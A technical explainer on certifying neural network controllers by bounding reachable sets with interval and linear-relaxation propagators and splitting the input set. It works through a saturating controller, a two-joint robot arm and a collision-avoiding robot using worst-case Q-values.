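# Certifying neural network controllers by splitting the input set

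## Neural controllers, reachable sets and why splitting the input helps

A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps measurements of a physical system to commands. For example, it might map joint angles to motor torques, or an aircraft's position and heading to a turn. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they describe it with equations for how its state, such as position and speed, changes over time. The controller and plant form a closed loop, because each command changes the state that the controller receives next. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial for control engineers, Everett (2021) calls a closed loop that contains a neural network a neural feedback loop.

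The inputs to such a network are never exact, because sensors are noisy, state estimates drift, and the starting position is usually known only to within some margin. Testing a single input therefore gives little assurance, and an engineer needs a guarantee that covers a whole set X of inputs. The set of all outputs that the network f can produce from X, written f(X), is its reachable set. Everett, Habibi and How (2020) point out in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* that computing f(X) exactly is intractable for networks of reasonable size, so they instead look for a set, as small as possible, that is certain to contain f(X). Such a set is called an over-approximation. If it contains no unsafe output, then neither does f(X), so it is enough to show that the network is safe on X.

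Certifying a controller by splitting uses two procedures, a propagator and a partitioner. The propagator bounds the network's output over a given set of inputs. The partitioner splits the input set X into smaller sets, called cells, and decides which cells to split further.

### A controller with two neurons

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) is a saturating controller, whose correction is proportional to the error until it reaches its limit. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces negative numbers with zero and is the most common nonlinear step in the networks discussed here. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the output equals x. Above 1, both terms grow at the same rate, so the output stays at 1. On the input set X = [0, 2], the true range of f is therefore [0, 1].

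Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the propagator that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the arithmetic in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. If the incoming intervals have centres μ and radii r, a linear layer with weights W and bias b produces intervals with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r. The radii use the absolute values of the weights because a weight's sign can flip an interval but doesn't change its width. Since a ReLU never decreases, applying it to both endpoints gives the new interval. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

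For the saturating controller, the input interval has centre 1 and radius 1. The first layer gives [0, 2] for x and [−1, 1] for x−1, and the ReLUs turn these into [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output layer subtracts the second interval from the first, so the centres 1 and 0.5 give a centre of 0.5, and the radii 1 and 0.5 add up to 1.5. The resulting bound is [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true output range.

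The bound is loose because interval arithmetic reduces each neuron to a lower and an upper bound, which loses the fact that both neurons share the same x. An output of −1 would need the first neuron at 0, which happens only at x = 0, and the second at 1, which happens only at x = 2. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this loss of information the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Their smallest example is 2x − x on [0, 1], where interval arithmetic returns [−1, 2] even though the function equals x.

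### Lines instead of numbers

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the propagator CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input x. To do this, it approximates each ReLU using earlier bounds l and u on the neuron's incoming value z.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z exactly.
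- If u ≤ 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0 exactly.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single line matches it. The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

Both lines in the unstable case are valid bounds, because ReLU is convex and so lies below its chord, and αz never exceeds max(0, z). CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU by one of its lines. To bound the output from above, it takes the upper line where the ReLU enters with a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. The resulting bound is linear in x, and a linear function over a box has its extremes at corners, so a formula gives them directly.

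On [0, 2] the first neuron of the example is always on and equals x. The second has z = x−1 between −1 and 1, so it is unstable, with upper line x/2 and lower line α(x−1). Subtracting gives

x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ (1−α)x + α.

The lower bound is 0 whatever α is. The upper bound is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. CROWN therefore returns [0, 2] with α = 0 and [0, 1], which is the exact range, with α = 1. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, here 1/2, and returns [0, 1.5].

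The slope that is optimal for a single neuron can be poor for the network. Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, u = |l|, so the rule gives α = 1 and the bound is exact. If the input set shrinks to [0, 1.9], u falls to 0.9, the rule gives α = 0, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 1.9, even though there are fewer inputs to cover. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a verifier that grew out of CROWN, leaves α free within its range.

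CROWN takes more computation than IBP, and its running time grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Even so, in 2018 it took only about a minute on one processor core to process a network with over 10,000 neurons.

### Cutting the input set

The other remedy keeps the same propagator but runs it on smaller sets. For example, we can split [0, 2] at x = 1 and run IBP on each half. On [0, 1], the second neuron outputs 0 and the bound is [0, 1]. On [1, 2], the neurons lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so the bound on their difference is [0, 2]. The union of the two bounds is [0, 2], which is tighter than [−1, 2], and further halving tightens it more.

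| Equal cells | Cell width | IBP bound on f | Excess over the true width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | [−1, 2] | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | [0, 1.5] | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | [0, 1.25] | 0.25 |

With CROWN the single cut at x = 1 finishes the job. Left of the cut the second neuron is always off and f(x) = x. Right of it both neurons are on and f(x) = x − (x−1) = 1. No unstable neuron remains, α drops out, and the union is exactly [0, 1]. (A verifier could also fix the neuron itself on or off instead of cutting the input, and here the two cuts coincide.)

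The union of the cell bounds is a valid bound for the whole set. Suppose the cells C₁, …, C_N cover X, and for each cell the propagator returns a set Bᵢ that contains f(Cᵢ). Any x in X lies in some Cᵢ, so f(x) lies in f(Cᵢ) and therefore in Bᵢ. The union of the Bᵢ therefore contains f(X). Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, prove this for a grid of equal cubes, but the same argument works for cells of any shape. Cells may overlap or extend beyond X, although extending beyond X can make the bound somewhat looser, but they must not leave any part of X uncovered.

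The proof also assumes that each Bᵢ is correct, but rounding errors on a computer can make it wrong. If a neuron's interval is [0.00000001, 0.00000002] and the machine rounds it to [0, 0], multiplying it by a later weight of 1,000 gives [0, 0] instead of [0.00001, 0.00002]. Wang and colleagues therefore round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

The excess in the last column of the table equals the cell width, and for every ReLU network the excess is at most proportional to cell width. A linear layer multiplies interval widths by at most a fixed factor, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and a ReLU never widens an interval. If L is the product of these factors over all layers, IBP's output over a cell of width w is at most Lw wide. This output interval contains the network's true value at every point of the cell, so it extends at most Lw beyond the true range on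 either side. The union over all cells therefore overshoots by at most Lw on each side, or 2Lw in total, and halving the cell width halves this bound. Wang and colleagues obtain the same bound from a theorem of interval analysis. In the example L = 2, so the bound is 4w, while the actual excess is w. In a deep network L can be enormous, and the bound then guarantees little until the cells are tiny.

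Combining a tighter propagator with finer input cells reduces error more than either does alone. Everett and colleagues tested this on ten random networks with two inputs and 100 hidden neurons, measuring error as the extra area of the estimate relative to the true output area. Without splitting, IBP had an error of 9.06 and CROWN 1.55. With up to 100 propagator calls on split inputs, IBP's error fell to 1.49, about the same as CROWN's without splitting, and CROWN's fell to 0.11.

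### Safe, unsafe, undecided

A certificate usually answers a yes-or-no question. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write it as an implication: if x is in X, then f(x) is in a set Y of acceptable outputs. The check has three possible outcomes. If the over-approximation fits inside Y, the network is safe. If someone finds an x in X whose output falls outside Y, the network is unsafe and x is the counterexample. If the over-approximation extends outside Y and no one finds a counterexample, the question is undecided, because the part outside Y may contain only outputs that the network cannot produce from X.

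Suppose the saturating controller's command has a limit of 1.3. IBP is undecided with one, two or four cells and proves safety with eight. If the limit is 0.9, a single evaluation at x = 1 shows that the controller exceeds it. If the limit is exactly 1, the controller respects it, but IBP cannot prove this with any number of equal cells, because its upper bound for cells of width w is 1 + w. CROWN proves it after splitting the input set once.

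A method is sound if it never returns "safe" when a violation exists. It is complete, in the survey's definition, if it also never returns "undecided" and never reports a violation that is not there. A single pass of IBP or CROWN is sound but incomplete. Repeated splitting brings the method closer to completeness. The standard procedure is branch and bound, which bounds the output on a cell, discards the cell if the bound settles the question there, and otherwise cuts the cell in two and puts both halves back on the list. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe searches for counterexamples first, continues the search inside the cells, and returns "unknown" if the time budget runs out. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, which uses a random network of five hidden neurons, a grid of 15 cells was not enough to settle a safety question, but a grid of 60 was.

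Random sampling can refute safety but cannot prove it. One bad sample is a counterexample, while any number of good samples leaves infinitely many inputs unchecked. For example, three extra ReLU neurons are enough to add a spike of any height to the saturating controller over an input interval 0.0001 wide. A thousand uniform samples from [0, 2] miss that interval about 95% of the time, and ten thousand still miss it about 60% of the time. Directed search does better but can still miss counterexamples. Gowal and colleagues show an image of a handwritten eight on which a gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no misclassification within the allowed perturbation. Exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network labelled a two.

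### The price of dimension

So far the input has been one number, but real states have more. Cutting every axis into five pieces gives 5ⁿ cells in n dimensions: 25 in two dimensions, 15,625 in six, and 244,140,625 in twelve. The state of a rigid body in flight has twelve dimensions: three for position, three for orientation, and a rate of change for each. At a thousandth of a second per cell, the two-dimensional grid takes 25 milliseconds and the twelve-dimensional one almost three days. IBP's error limit shrinks in proportion to cell width, so halving the limit on a uniform grid takes 2ⁿ times as many cells, which is four times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve.

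Three things make this exponential growth more manageable. The growth depends on the number of uncertain inputs, and Everett recommends splitting mainly where that number is small, even if the full state is large. Cells are independent, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. A partitioner that chooses its cells can also avoid the unnecessary cuts of a uniform grid. In the saturating controller, all of IBP's error comes from cells to the right of x = 1, so the cuts inside the left half did not tighten the bounds. The number of cells still grows exponentially when every input is uncertain and the network is difficult to bound everywhere.

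### Four kinds of guarantee

"Certified" can mean quite different things for a controller, and each of the following is a separate claim.

A guarantee on one network output, like the one proved above, ensures that the command stays within bounds for every input in X and does not depend on the plant.

Some networks score several possible actions and take the one with the highest score. For these networks, a guarantee on one decision means that the same action wins for every input in X, not that the action is a good one. Bounding each score separately is sound but can be too loose to prove that one action always wins. For example, if two actions score x and x − 0.5 on [0, 2], their intervals, [0, 2] and [−0.5, 1.5], overlap even though the first always wins by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both avoid this problem by folding the subtraction of scores into the last layer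 and bounding the difference directly.

A guarantee over a finite run must also account for the plant. Applying the controller and plant to a set X₀ of starting states gives the set R₁ of possible next states, and repeating this step gives R₂ and so on up to R_N. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the usual goal, called reach-avoid, as requiring that R_N lie inside a goal set and that no Rₜ along the way touch the states to avoid. Over-approximations of the Rₜ suffice, for the same reason as before, but their errors now compound because each computed set is the starting point for the next.

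Suppose x is a cart's distance from a line, and each step moves the cart back by half the command, so that the next state is x − f(x)/2. From [0, 2], the true next set is [0, 1.5]. Bounding the command first with IBP gives [−1, 2], and applying every command in that range to every state gives [−1, 2.5], so the set appears to grow when it actually shrinks. Even the exact command range, [0, 1], gives only [−0.5, 2], because every command is still paired with every state. Everett and colleagues identify this pairing of extreme commands with every state as a source of excessive conservatism, and they carry CROWN's lines through the plant's equations instead. In the example, the lines with α = 0 give a next state between x/2 and 0.75x, and hence the exact set [0, 1.5]. Setting α = 1, which gave the exact bound on the command, gives a looser bound on the next state, [−0.5, 1.5]. Splitting the input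 into eight cells also helps, tightening IBP's [−1, 2.5] to [−0.125, 1.625].

A proof for N steps does not cover step N + 1, so a guarantee for all future time needs another idea. One approach is to find a forward invariant set, meaning one that the loop cannot leave. For the cart, [0, 2] is such a set. One step of computation shows that every state in [0, 2] moves to a state in [0, 1.5], which is part of [0, 2], so by induction the cart stays in [0, 2] forever. The looser bound [−0.5, 1.5] would not have proved this, because it extends below zero. The line 0.75x also proves convergence, because the distance falls by at least a quarter at every step and so tends to zero. For most plants, no measured quantity shrinks at every step, so somebody has to construct a function of the state that does.

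## A two-joint robot arm: from a uniform grid to guided splitting

A guarantee on one network output is the easiest kind to obtain because it does not involve a plant. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried four ways of splitting the input set on the same small example, a network that predicts the hand coordinates x and y of a two-joint robot arm from its joint angles θ₁ and θ₂. The network has five hidden neurons, which use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, instead of ReLU.

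Xiang and colleagues introduced the example in 2017. The arm normally works with both joint angles between 5π/12 and 7π/12 radians (75° to 105°), and all the training data came from this zone. A buffer zone, which the arm enters only occasionally, extends the range to between π/3 and 2π/3 (60° to 120°). The network counts as safe if its predicted position satisfies −14 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 17 whenever both angles lie between 60° and 120°. Three quarters of this square of angles lies outside the zone that supplied the training data, so accuracy in training is weak evidence of how the network behaves there.

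A proof of this condition covers the network's predictions, not the arm. If the network mispredicts the hand's position when a joint is at 62°, the predicted position can stay inside the safe box while the hand leaves it. To extend the proof to the arm, an engineer would also have to bound the prediction error and shrink the safe box by that bound.

### Maximum sensitivity

The 2017 propagator runs the network once at the centre of a cell and then bounds how far the output can move from there. Xiang and colleagues define the maximum sensitivity of a network F at an input x, written ε_F(x, δ), as the smallest ε for which

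‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ ≤ ε whenever ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ.

Here ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, so the condition on Δx describes a square cell of radius δ around x. An upper bound on this quantity is enough for a certificate, and we can calculate one layer by layer. For a layer whose input lies within δ of a centre x, the calculation is as follows.

1. For each neuron with weights w and bias b, find the smallest and largest incoming values. Over a square cell these are w·x + b minus and plus δ times the sum of the absolute weights.
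2. Apply the activation function to both extremes, and record the larger of the two distances from the neuron's output at the centre. This works for any function that never decreases, including tanh and ReLU.
3. Take the largest distance over all the neurons in the layer. This number becomes δ for the next layer, and the layer's outputs at the centre become the next x.

Step 3 makes the bound looser than it needs to be, because it assigns every neuron in the layer the radius of the most sensitive one. For the saturating controller ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) on [0, 2], the two neurons output 1 and 0 at the centre, x = 1, and each can move by at most 1. The calculation therefore allows the second neuron any output from −1 to 1, although a ReLU never goes below zero. The resulting bound on the controller is [−1, 3], whereas IBP gave [−1, 2].

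*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps a separate interval for each neuron, which amounts to IBP. This gives much tighter output bounds, even in a tiny network. The 2017 paper prints the weights of a random network with the same shape as the arm's, and a grid of 25 cells of radius 0.1. On the middle cell, maximum sensitivity gives an output box 1.45 wide in both directions, while separate intervals give a box of 0.81 by 0.92. The true outputs span roughly 0.34 by 0.49.

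### A uniform grid of joint angles

The 2017 partitioner covers the input set with equal cells and takes the union of their bounds. Xiang and colleagues measured how much computation it needs on the random network, with a unit square as the input set.

| Cell radius | Cells | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 |

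The time grew less than sixfold over the whole table, much more slowly than the number of cells, presumably because fixed overheads took up most of the time on the coarse grids.

With cells of radius 0.05, the union of the bounds for the arm extended outside the safe box, so it was still unclear whether the network was safe. Xiang and colleagues then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe output, which supported safety without proving it. With cells of radius 0.02, the union fitted inside the box, so the network was safe. The square of angles is about 1.05 radians wide, so the coarse grid needs 11 cells per side, or 121 in all, and the fine grid needs 27 per side, or 729.

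Before computing any bounds, their routine also checks the output at every cell centre and returns "unsafe" if any output violates the condition. Obtaining these outputs takes no extra computation because the propagator uses them anyway.

### Splitting only near the unsafe set

Cutting a large cell into dozens of small ones is wasted work if its output bound is already far from the unsafe set. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, avoid this by using the safety condition to choose which cells to cut. Their procedure, a form of branch and bound, drops a cell if its output bound doesn't touch the unsafe set and halves it otherwise.

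When no cells are left, the network is safe. If some cell has shrunk to a preset width and its bound still touches the unsafe set, the procedure stops and returns "uncertain". It never returns "unsafe", because it doesn't check any individual outputs. If the network had a real violation, the procedure would split the cells around it down to the preset width and then return "uncertain".

The guided procedure needed 15 cells for the arm, while the uniform grid needed 729. A second test used a random network with five hidden layers of ten neurons, an input square from −5 to 5 on each side, and an unsafe set where both outputs are at least 1. In that test, the guided procedure needed 4,095 cells and the uniform grid needed 111,556.

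These ratios somewhat overstate the benefit of guided splitting. The grid counts come from the 2017 method with its maximum-sensitivity bounds, while the guided procedure used separate intervals for each neuron. A uniform grid with the tighter intervals would probably have proved the arm safe with fewer than 729 cells, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

The same paper also tests a network with 400 inputs that classifies handwritten digits in 20-by-20-pixel images. Only nine pixels in one corner were uncertain. After 512 bisections, the procedure proved that no change to those pixels within a range of ±0.5 could alter the label of a particular image. Halving each of the nine uncertain inputs once gives 2⁹ = 512 cells, so the number of bisections seems to depend on the number of uncertain pixels rather than the total number of pixels.

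### Splitting only what lies outside the samples

An engineer may want a tight estimate of the outputs before there is an unsafe set to check, or may want to check several unsafe sets later. For these cases, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the safety condition with a test based on random samples. Their method runs the network on randomly sampled inputs and finds the smallest box that contains the outputs. It then bisects cells as before, but stops splitting a cell once its output bound lies inside this box.

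The proof remains valid when samples guide the splitting. Every sampled output is a real output, so any box that contains the whole reachable set must also contain the sample box. A cell whose bound lies inside the sample box therefore cannot enlarge the final answer, and splitting it further would not help. Poor sampling makes the sample box too small, so the method splits more cells than necessary, but the result is still a valid over-approximation.

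On the arm, Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 samples and a minimum cell width of 0.01, and the method finished with 397 cells. They compared it with a uniform grid of 16,384 cells, which is the number produced by halving the square of angles until every cell is narrower than 0.01, giving 128 cells per side. The two estimates agreed to four decimal places, with x between −12.0258 and 1.1173 and y between 2.8432 and 14.8902. This agreement suggests that both runs used the same interval arithmetic, in which case the whole saving comes from the partitioner. The estimate lies inside the safe box with almost 2 units to spare on every side.

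| Method and network | Cells | Uniform grid | Time | Time for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-guided, arm | 15 | 729 | 0.27 s | not reported |
| Specification-guided, random network | 4,095 | 111,556 | 21.45 s | 294.37 s |
| Simulation-guided, arm | 397 | 16,384 | 0.14 s | 4.43 s |

The arm needed far more cells in 2020 than in 2018 because the task had changed from answering a yes-or-no question to finding a tight box, which is harder. Bounds for a yes-or-no answer can be loose wherever the unsafe set is far away, but a tight box needs fine cells all along its edges. The times are comparable only within a row, because the 15 cells took longer than the 397.

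In both papers, the time fell by a smaller factor than the number of cells. One likely reason is that a bisecting method has to compute bounds for each large cell to determine whether to cut it. Ending with N cells therefore takes 2N − 1 bounds, whereas a grid of N cells takes N.

The 2020 algorithm as printed contains an error that affects soundness. It removes a cell from the list, and if that cell is already at the minimum width but its bound still lies partly outside the sample box, the loop ends. The algorithm then returns the union of the bounds for the finished cells and the cells still on the list. The removed cell is in neither group, so code that follows the listing literally would leave a hole in the cover. Putting the cell back before stopping fixes this. A certificate therefore depends on the partitioner's bookkeeping as much as on the propagator's bounds. *Proving Termination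 and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) deals with that bookkeeping in VERAPAK, a verifier that splits boxes of inputs until it has classified all of them as safe or unsafe, or runs out of time.

### Cutting the worst cell first

Each of these methods paired one way of bounding with one way of splitting. In 2020, Everett and colleagues separated the two. In their framework, an outer routine called the analyzer sets the shape of the output estimate and the stopping condition, such as a time limit or a maximum number of propagator calls. It also selects a partitioner, which splits the input set, and a propagator, which bounds the output. Any partitioner can work with any propagator. The simulation-guided method is one of many possible combinations, and swapping one part at a time shows how much each contributes.

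Separating the splitting procedure from the software that computes the bounds remains useful. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Scepter, a tool that generates bounding code specialised to a single network. Its developers replaced only the bounding software and kept the splitting procedure and its settings fixed. With Scepter, the procedure processed cells faster and so proved properties that the baseline had left undecided.

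Everett and colleagues also proposed a new partitioner called greedy simulation-guided. It differs from the 2020 method only in which cell it takes from the list next.

1. Run the network on N random inputs and draw a boundary around the outputs.
2. Bound the output over the whole input set, and put this single cell on the list.
3. Take from the list the cell whose output bound extends furthest beyond the sample boundary.
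4. Cut that cell in half, bound the output on each half, and put both halves on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no cell's bound extends beyond the boundary or the stopping condition applies.
6. Return a shape that encloses the samples and the bounds of all remaining cells.

Everett and colleagues write that the older method always splits the cell it added last. It can therefore spend a long time on cells that don't affect the current estimate. This can happen with the saturating controller when IBP is the propagator and the samples fill [0, 1]. Cuts at x = 1 and x = 1.5 leave three cells. The cell [0, 1] needs no more work, and the cells [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] both have the bound [0.5, 1.5]. Suppose both methods now cut [1.5, 2] into two cells, each with the bound [0.75, 1.25]. The older method then cuts one of these new cells, then one of its halves, and so on, while the untouched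 cell [1, 1.5] keeps the overall upper bound at 1.5. The greedy method cuts [1, 1.5] next, which lowers the upper bound to 1.25.

At that point the greedy method has five cells, while a uniform grid needed eight to reach the same bound. But the greedy method has called IBP nine times, once for each final cell and once for each of the four cells it cut, so it saves no calls on an example this small. It saves calls when most of the input set needs no cutting.

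A second version, the adaptive greedy partitioner, tries to find such a region at the start, before it makes any cuts.

1. Draw the sample boundary as before, and find an input whose output lies in the middle of the sampled outputs.
2. Grow a box around this input in fixed steps, calling the propagator each time, for as long as the output bound stays inside the sample boundary.
3. Divide the rest of the input set into rectangles around the grown box.
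4. Run the greedy partitioner with these rectangles as its starting list.
5. Merge its result with the output bound of the grown box.

On the saturating controller, the middle output is 0.5 and the box grows from x = 0.5 until it fills [0, 1]. Any further growth would push the IBP bound past 1. This leaves the greedy partitioner only [1, 2], the source of all of IBP's error.

Everett and colleagues defined the adaptive version only for two inputs, where step 3 leaves at most four rectangles, and left higher dimensions to future work. The geometry extends to n dimensions, since slicing slabs off one axis at a time leaves at most 2n boxes. A harder problem is that a box in the middle of a high-dimensional set can be fairly wide along every axis and still fill very little of the volume. For example, a box that spans 80% of each axis fills 64% of a square but only 7% of a twelve-dimensional cube.

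Both versions cut cells in the middle, and Everett and colleagues prove that this is the best place in a simple case, IBP on a single linear layer with two outputs. Suppose that moving across the cell along one input changes the two outputs by amounts of size a₁ and a₂. Cutting that input at a fraction r of its range then shrinks the area of the union of the bounds by 2r(1 − r)a₁a₂, which is largest at r = 1/2. Halving the same input forever saves a₁a₂ in total. An input that affects only one of the outputs saves no area however often the partitioner cuts it, so the choice of axis matters too. (Some verifiers for aircraft networks use gradients to make that choice.)

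For a single linear layer, IBP already gives the smallest box around the outputs, so splitting the input set trims the corners of the union of the output boxes but leaves the box around that union unchanged. Any improvement in that box has to come from the nonlinear steps and later layers, which the analysis does not cover.

### The shape of the estimate

The greedy partitioner measures how far a cell's bound extends beyond the sample boundary, so the cells it splits depend on how that boundary is drawn. Everett and colleagues use three kinds of boundary.

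When only the smallest value of each output matters, the partitioner splits the cell whose lower bound is furthest below the sampled minimum and ignores how far the upper bounds exceed the sampled maximum. This suits a controller that compares actions by their worst-case scores.

For a box, the boundary is the smallest box that contains the samples, and excess on any side counts. The simulation-guided method of 2020 could produce only boxes.

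The convex hull is the smallest convex shape around the outputs, like a rubber band stretched around pins. It can be much smaller than the box. Suppose the sampled outputs lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A cell with output bound [0, 0.2] × [0.8, 1] lies in a corner of the sample box, so a partitioner that estimates a box never cuts it. A partitioner that estimates the convex hull would cut it early, because the cell's output bound is far from the diagonal.

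### Results on the arm

Everett and colleagues gave each method two seconds to estimate the convex hull of the arm's hand positions over the same square of angles as before. Error again means extra area relative to the true area, which they obtained by exhaustive sampling. Switching from the simulation-guided partitioner to the greedy one, while keeping IBP, reduced the error by 80%. Also switching the propagator from IBP to CROWN brought the total reduction to 96%. Each change therefore cut the error to about a fifth of its previous value.

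Some of the 80% probably comes from scoring convex hulls and not from the greedy choice of cell. The older method stops cutting a cell once its bound is inside the sample box, so it leaves coarse cells in the corners that a convex hull cuts off. Comparing box estimates on the arm would have isolated the effect of cutting the worst cell first.

In another experiment, they replaced the arm network's tanh neurons with ReLUs and tracked error against computation time for several combinations of partitioner and propagator. These included a slower propagator based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. The greedy partitioner with CROWN needed about a fifth of the computation that the simulation-guided method with IBP needed for the same accuracy, and it offered the best trade-off at almost every time limit.

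The adaptive version improved little on the plain greedy partitioner. On a random ReLU network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs, both had an error of 0.018 after two seconds of computation with CROWN, with 280 cells for the plain version and 275 for the adaptive one. The simulation-guided method with CROWN had an error more than four times as large.

### Where the greedy choice loses

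The greedy partitioner's advantage was less consistent in Everett and colleagues' tests on random networks, with a budget of 100 propagator calls. On networks with two inputs, 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, the older rule gave tighter lower bounds and boxes when the propagator was CROWN or Fast-Lin.

One possible explanation is that distance beyond the samples is an imperfect guide to how much a cut will tighten the bounds. Samples usually miss the most extreme outputs, so the bound for the cell that contains the true minimum will extend beyond the sample boundary however finely the partitioner cuts that cell. The greedy rule can then keep splitting it before cells with looser bounds. A tight propagator makes this more likely, because once the bounds are nearly exact, most of what lies outside the boundary is real output that the samples missed.

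Unlike IBP, CROWN can also give looser bounds when a cell shrinks, because it may choose worse slopes for the smaller cell, as it did for the saturating controller. A partitioner that discards a cell's bound when it cuts the cell can therefore end up with a worse estimate than before. Xiang and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that shrinking a cell never loosens interval bounds, and Everett and colleagues' statement that partitioning "cannot hurt" also concerns interval bounds.

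Splitting greatly reduced the error for LSTMs, networks with an internal memory for processing sequences, but the greedy rule added little further improvement. Everett and colleagues used IBP and allowed uncertainty in two inputs at the last time step. For one of the three output shapes, the error was 116 without splitting, 5.55 with the simulation-guided partitioner and 4.90 with the greedy one. For another shape, the greedy rule reduced the error only from 1.83 to 1.80.

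Every method did worse with more uncertain inputs. On networks with four uncertain inputs and ten outputs, the greedy partitioner with CROWN still had an error of 552 for one shape after 100 calls. In four dimensions, 100 cells is only about three per axis, so this budget divides the input set very coarsely.

### Keeping what the larger cell proved

Cutting a cell in half can loosen the computed bounds. The parent cell's bound still holds for every input in each half, so a partitioner can keep whichever bound is tighter, the half's or the parent's. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use this rule in a branch-and-bound method that they test on a robotic arm among other examples. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a verifier that searches over the on-off states of neurons. When the search rules out a combination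 of states in one cell, the verifier saves that conflict and reuses it in all the smaller cells cut from that cell.

Entesari and colleagues choose a direction c in the output space instead of using a sample boundary. They look for the smallest value of c·f(x), the network's output measured along that direction. Repeating this for several directions encloses the outputs in a polygon, or in a polytope when there are more than two outputs.

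Their propagator is similar to maximum sensitivity. It evaluates c·f at the centre of a cell and subtracts (L/2) × d to get a lower bound, where d is the length of the cell's diagonal and L is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast c·f(x) can change with x. Finding a good L takes a lot of computation, but they do it only once for the whole input set, and each new cell then needs little more than one run of the network. The partitioner cuts the cells with the lowest lower bounds along their longest sides. It discards any cell whose lower bound is above a value of c·f already computed at some centre, because the minimum cannot lie in that cell.

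The search ends when the lowest value found and the lowest remaining bound differ by less than a chosen ε. It must end eventually, because this difference is at most ε within any cell whose diagonal is no longer than 2ε/L. The greedy partitioner has no built-in target accuracy, but the gap between its estimate and the sample boundary shows how much of the estimate could still be excess.

Using one constant everywhere gives loose bounds where the output changes slowly. The saturating controller's output never changes faster than its input, so L = 1, and on [0, 2] the method gives 1 ± 1, or [0, 2], which is tighter than both maximum sensitivity and IBP. On the right half, [1, 2], the output is always 1, but the method gives [0.5, 1.5] because L is set by the slope on the left half. CROWN's bound on [1, 2] is exact.

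## A collision-avoiding robot with uncertain sensors: certifying one decision

The arm network only predicts a position. A robot steered by a network has to act even when its sensors leave the situation unclear, and bounds on the network's outputs can help select the action.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) studied a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting one other agent, such as a pedestrian. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and repeatedly picks one of 11 changes of heading, evenly spaced from 30° left to 30° right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

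The robot learns from these rewards by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Its network estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the total reward that the robot can expect if it takes that action now:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here s is the current state, a is the action, rₜ is the reward t steps later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A deep Q-network takes the state as input and outputs one score per action. Normally the robot takes the action with the highest score.

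A score combines speed and safety. With discounting, a slow route that always reaches the goal can score 0.5. Without discounting, a robot that reaches the goal in 60% of runs and collides in the other 40% also scores 0.5, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

### The robust rule

Suppose the robot measures the state as ŝ, and input i can be wrong by up to εᵢ. The true state then lies somewhere in a box B around ŝ. A verifier could check whether one action has the highest score throughout B, but if none does, the robot still has to move. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rank the actions by their worst-case Q-values and take the best:

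Q_L(ŝ, a) = min Q(s, a) over all s in B,

a* = the action a with the largest Q_L(ŝ, a).

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for a moving robot. Their algorithm, CARRL, replaces Q_L with a guaranteed lower bound Q_l from Fast-Lin, the propagator that bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Fast-Lin places a linear function A·s + c below each action's score, and the smallest value of that function over the box is

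Q_l(ŝ, a) = A·ŝ + c − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|.

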